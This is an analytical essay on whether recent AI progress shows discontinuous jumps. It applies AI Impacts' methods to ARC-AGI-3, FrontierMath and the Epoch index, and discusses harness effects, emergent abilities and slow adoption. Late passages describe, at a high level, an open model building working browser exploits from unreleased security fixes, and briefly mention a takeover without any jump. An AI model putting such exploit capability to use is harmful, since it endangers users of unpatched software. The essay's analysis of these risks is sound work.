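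AlexNet, the image-recognition program, mislabelled 16.4 per cent of the images in the 2012 ImageNet contest. The best entries had mislabelled 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates a jump of three, four or six years, depending on how one expresses the error:

| Measure | Gain from 2010 to 2011 | Gain from 2011 to 2012 | Jump |
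|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | about 3 years |
| Logarithm of error rate | 0.089 | 0.453 | about 4 years |
| 1 ÷ error rate | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | about 6 years |

Two earlier contests are too few to show which of these was the real trend. AI Impacts prefers the second or third, because cutting an error rate from 50 to 49 per cent should be easier than cutting it from 2 to 1 per cent.

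No system could have made a ten-year jump in the raw error rate, because eleven years of progress in one year, at 2.4 points a year, would have taken the error from 25.8 per cent to below zero. AlexNet's failure to reach the threshold is therefore weak evidence about how surprising it was.

### Sorting today's AI measures

A chess program is built to win at chess, so its rating closely measures how well it serves its purpose. General AI models have many uses, so a score on one set of puzzles is a product feature by AI Impacts' definitions.

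ARC-AGI-3, a test made by the ARC Prize foundation, is a recent example. It puts AI models into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and scores how efficiently they solve them compared with people. Every leading model scored below 1 per cent at the launch in March 2026, according to The Decoder, and the best scored about 0.5 per cent. In June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a record of 1.5 per cent for a model from the AI company Anthropic. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2 per cent for a newer Anthropic model on 24 July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent on 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

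FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, is another single test. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best score in July 2025 at about 5 per cent, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98 per cent. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, corrected many of the problems in between and cut the total from 50 to 43.

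Combined indices, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, are broader because they put many tests on a single scale. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose from 162.5 in June 2026 to 167 with Astra in September. The index still measures what models can do under test conditions, so it is closer to a performance proxy than to a measure of economic value.

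The share of firms that use AI is an even broader measure and belongs with the industry trends. It rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same US Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

How much Astra appears to have improved on earlier models depends on the measure. Its ARC-AGI-3 score was about twice the previous record. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it scored 61 on an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, the same as the model it replaced. Astra gave false answers less often on a knowledge test and did better at long office tasks, but it got worse at banking support, scientific programming and a set of tasks weighted by economic importance.

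Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index with harder tasks within days. Astra tied for first place on the new version, so its apparent lack of progress was partly due to the old mix of tests. Even so, a model can make a very large gain on one test and score worse on others.

### How large were the jumps?

For the Epoch index, the calculation is simple. A gain of 4.5 points at 14 points a year is worth

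4.5 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 3.9 months

and a little under three months had passed. Astra was therefore about one month ahead of the trend.

This lead is too small to distinguish from noise. Epoch AI publishes a range of plausible scores for each model. The range is 140.9 to 143.7 for o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, and 142.6 to 147.3 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One month of progress is 1.2 points, so ranges of three to five points correspond to roughly three or four months.

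ARC-AGI-3 gives much less stable results. On a straight line from late March to 24 July, the record rose by about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, Astra's gain of 32.5 points equals more than four months of progress. It came after 41 days, which puts Astra three months ahead of the trend.

But the earlier scores curve upward, from 0.5 to 1.5 to 30.2 per cent, and AI Impacts would usually treat such a series as exponential. An exponential through the March and July scores gives an impossible 121 per cent by 3 September. Astra's score would be about three weeks behind that trend, and even a perfect score on that date would have been slightly late.

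A curve fitted to the log-odds, ln(score ÷ (100 − score)), suits percentages better because it flattens as the score approaches 0 or 100. On this scale, the trend predicts almost exactly the score Astra achieved.

The Anthropic model's record in July may have been the bigger surprise. Its score of 30.2 per cent was about five years ahead of a straight line from March to June, but about four months ahead of an exponential. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent by the end of July, and if that result came first, the lead over the straight line falls to less than a year. Three or four data points are too few to tell which figure is right.

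TNW reports that OpenAI's launch page first listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8 per cent on FrontierMath, then at 78, then at 83. If those are Tier 4 scores and the record had risen steadily from 5 per cent in July 2025, Astra's 98 per cent was two to four months ahead of that trend, depending on which score is used.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a new record of 174 on the Epoch index, set by Claude Fable 5.2 in November. That is higher than the trend before Astra would have predicted. If the old and new scores are comparable, the record rose seven points in about two months, which puts it roughly four months ahead of the trend.

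Older and newer scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) may not be comparable. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry 2026) describes a new statistical method for the index. Globaia, which displays Epoch's data, lists GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 122, whereas older Epoch tables list it at about 126. If the new method stretched the scale, some of Fable 5.2's apparent lead comes from the revision.

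The clearest break in the index is a change of speed. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. It links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. One of the first reasoning models, o1, raised the record by six points in about three months, which put it about six months ahead of the older pace.

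In November, Linford reported that evaluators had found that Anthropic's pace had doubled (*Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, 2026). If the evaluators are right, the growth rate has changed again, which needn't involve a jump.

### Why ten years is the wrong threshold

AI Impacts set its ten-year threshold for a study that included medieval books and sailing ships. In areas where AI progresses quickly, an advance could astonish every expert and still fall far short of that threshold.

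| Measure | Recent pace | What ten extra years of progress would require |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch index | 14 points a year | A gain of 140 points, more than three times the rise from GPT-4 to Astra |
| Computing power used for training | Fivefold a year | A roughly ten-million-fold increase |
| Length of task that AI can do alone | Doubles every 4 months | A billion-fold increase |
| ARC-AGI-3 | About 7.5 points a month | A gain of almost 900 points on a scale that ends at 100 |
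| US firms using AI | About 6 points a year | A rise from 22 to 82 per cent |

The rates of progress for computing power and task length come from Globaia. The task-length row is perhaps the most absurd. If the best system could do tasks that take a person an hour, after a ten-year jump it could do tasks that take a person more than 120,000 years.

A large increase in spending wouldn't produce a jump that reaches the threshold either. Suppose a government secretly trained a model with ten thousand times as much computing power as anyone had used before. If the most computing power used to train a model were growing fivefold a year, the government's model would be less than six years early. An AI project would need a far bigger lead in resources than the Manhattan Project had to produce a jump of the same number of years, although people often cite the Manhattan Project's size as a reason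 to expect jumps.

Tests with a maximum score have a further limit:

largest possible jump = (maximum − last score) ÷ rate of progress − time elapsed

For ARC-AGI-3 in September, this gives eight months on the straight-line trend. When a test goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved within a year or two, the largest possible jump is usually a matter of months. The arithmetic rules out ten-year jumps in such tests, so their absence isn't evidence that AI progresses smoothly.

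We could improve on the ten-year rule by measuring surprise on its own, comparing each advance with the usual errors of forecasts made from the same trend, as Farmer and Lafond did for costs. An advance might count as a jump if it fell outside the range that should contain 95 per cent of new results. This requires a series long enough to estimate those errors, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't have yet.

To decide whether an advance matters, we can compare how early it came with how long people need to respond. If a company needs six months to build and test safeguards for a new ability, an advance that arrives two weeks early probably doesn't cause trouble, but one that arrives nine months early does, even though it is less than a tenth the size of what AI Impacts would count as a moderate jump.

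The second comparison also covers rapid progress without jumps. An ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. A law that takes two years to pass would then apply to systems 64 times as capable as the ones lawmakers had studied, even if progress stayed exactly on trend. A smooth trend is reassuring only if it is slow enough for people to keep up with.

### One model, two scores

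ARC Prize published two scores for the model Astra on the same day: 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a second one. A harness is the software around a model that passes it the task, stores its notes and carries out its choices.

The two harnesses differ mainly in what information they keep. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories into summaries. OpenAI offers both functions to its customers.

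The choice of harness has an effect as large as the jumps themselves. Astra's 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness is three months ahead of the straight-line trend, and its 99.9 per cent with a different harness is eight months ahead. TNW reported that the most widely circulated comparison, which it had also published, was between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol earned its score with the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is between 62.7 and 7.8 per cent.

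OpenAI had already shown how much memory matters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. At the pace of the official record, a 25-point gain would take more than three months, and OpenAI achieved it without changing the model.

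Even with one harness, a jump can depend on how much reasoning users set Astra to do before each move. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent at the maximum setting and 17.5 per cent at the "low" setting. The second score is well below the July record, so there would have been no new record if ARC Prize had tested only that setting. With the Provider Adapter, the same range of settings changed the score by only about three points.

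Astra's gain is still real. Its lead over Sol is very large on the Standard harness, and with the Provider Adapter it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than AI for longer, but it found that once a leading model understands how a game works, the model usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change", although it doesn't claim that the model is AGI.

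Some of the ability may have existed before Astra. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, the model with the July record, went from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level with a harness from the chipmaker Nvidia. But a harness can contain solutions that its human designers worked out. According to The Decoder, an older Anthropic model scored 97.1 per cent on a known game with a harness hand-built for that game, and zero on an unfamiliar one. A high score with a special harness can therefore reflect an ability that the standard test missed, or help that wouldn't carry over to anything else.

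### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about a similar problem involving the size of language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that one couldn't predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, for example, models could hardly add three-digit numbers until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and then accuracy rose sharply.

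Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring often creates the jump. If a model has to get every symbol of an answer right, and errors are independent, then

chance of a correct answer = (chance of getting one symbol right)^(number of symbols)

A model that gets each symbol right 80 per cent of the time gets a whole ten-symbol answer right 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent accuracy per symbol, that rises to 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent, to 90 per cent. Steady improvement on each symbol therefore looks like a sudden leap when whole answers are scored. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92 per cent of the apparent emergent abilities in a large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules, both of which give no credit for near misses.

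The leap still matters if the task requires a completely correct answer. A bank can't use a transfer with nine of ten digits right, and a program with one fatal error won't run. For such tasks, the all-or-nothing score is the right measure, and the smoother score is mainly useful for anticipating the leap.

Later work suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their error in predicting text fell below a certain point, even with scores that give partial credit.

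Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, each run tended to either succeed or fail, with few results in between. The chance of success changed gradually as the models got larger. A researcher who trains one model of each size could therefore see a sudden breakthrough even though the odds had changed smoothly. Companies are in much the same position, because they usually train only one model at the largest size.

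OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its base models over time, according to the commentator Zvi in *AI #197*, and suggested that this smooth measure could help people understand and pace AI development. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of ten means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could give early warning that models are improving faster than usual. But GPT-3 roughly continued an established trend in perplexity, and that trend alone wasn't enough to predict when models would be able to do three-digit addition. A smooth measure can show how fast models are improving in general without showing which tasks they will soon be able to do.

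Combining tests smooths progress in a similar way. Suppose an index averages fifty tests, and every month a different one goes from 0 to 100 per cent in a single day. The average rises by a steady two points a month, even though every test score jumps. Epoch's method is more complicated than an average, but its smooth trend is also compatible with frequent jumps in individual abilities.

### Slow adoption and gradual effects

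In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, reassuringly, that a sudden jump in AI's abilities need not have sudden effects. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and from the spread of those products through society, and each stage has its own pace. Even if methods improve suddenly, companies still have to build reliable products, workers have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they operate.

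They expect the last stage to take decades in many areas, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that tests measure what matters at work. GPT-4 reportedly did better on the American bar exam than most human candidates, but practicing law is different from answering exam questions.

Adoption limits how much a sudden improvement in AI can raise total output. As a rough calculation, suppose 22 per cent of firms use AI, those firms produce 22 per cent of output, and AI raises their output by 2 per cent. If a new model doubles that benefit overnight, total output rises by about 0.4 per cent. That is less than three months of growth in an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year.

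The calculation would change if AI spread much faster than earlier technologies. People already own the devices they need, and a company can give every customer a new model on the same day. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily AI use has more than doubled and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any other transformative technology. He also cites an upper estimate that nearly two billion AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could soon exist if they run on cheap models.

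AI developers can also use a new model in their own research before anyone else adopts it. If that helped them build the next model much sooner, progress could accelerate even if hospitals and law firms were slow to adopt the models. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for the wider economy than for the few companies that build the models.

The evidence from Astra doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work (EconoTimes, 2026). A large gain on that test would have suggested that the leap extended beyond puzzles, though it wouldn't have shown that employers were getting more done.

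### When one ability is enough

A technology's economic benefits usually grow with the number of people who use it, but some harms depend on the single most capable attacker, so they correspond to a record in AI Impacts' data rather than a total. A dangerous ability is a product feature, so the historical pattern gives more reason to expect jumps in it than in economic benefits. Slow adoption by everyone else offers little protection against such harms.

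The best current example is in computer security. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an AI model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. An attacker can learn from a fix where the weakness is, and everyone who hasn't installed the fix remains exposed.

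This case has a threshold, as the gun example does. Suppose 5 per cent of users receive a fix each day, so that everyone has it after twenty days. An attacker who needs thirty days to turn the fix into an attack is too late to reach anyone, and cutting the time to twenty-one days doesn't change that. But if it takes one day, 95 per cent of users are still exposed, or 190 million people for a browser with 200 million users. Slow adoption delays AI's economic effects, but here it increases the damage because users are slow to receive the fix.

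The manufacturers' effort that kept the gun's value from jumping doesn't help the victims of a computer attack either. An attacker may spend more to get a better attack, but the people whose computers he breaks into lose just as much regardless of what he spent.

Defenders can use the same abilities. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and that OpenAI offers it only to approved security customers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that automatic searches for flaws tend to favour defenders, who can repair their software before attackers find them. This advantage depends on how quickly repairs reach users. Restricting access works only for models that a company keeps on its own computers, which excludes GLM 5.3.

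The damage has not clearly jumped so far. Data that Stewart lists seem to show no rise in cyber incidents since the release of Claude Fable 5. In *AI #195*, Zvi later reported another weekly increase, but most of the affected organisations denied having been attacked. Some blamed AI traffic that overloaded their systems, or crashes caused by urgent repairs. A count of incidents combines all of these, so it could miss a change in the most serious attacks.

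Encryption could be a more extreme case, because a method that broke one widely used cipher would threaten many systems at once. Zvi reports that, after recent advances in cryptography, American security agencies and eight large technology companies have urged a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers can't break. He considered the situation unclear when he wrote, so his report isn't yet evidence that AI has caused such a jump.

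A dangerous group or system might not need a jump. Grace thought in 2018 that someone could take over the world without a sudden step in any measure, though she considered a takeover with one more likely. Steady progress can also make an attack available to many more people. If the price of a working browser attack halved every four months, it would fall from $1,000 to $125 in a year, and the change would not show up in the Epoch index or the share of firms using AI.
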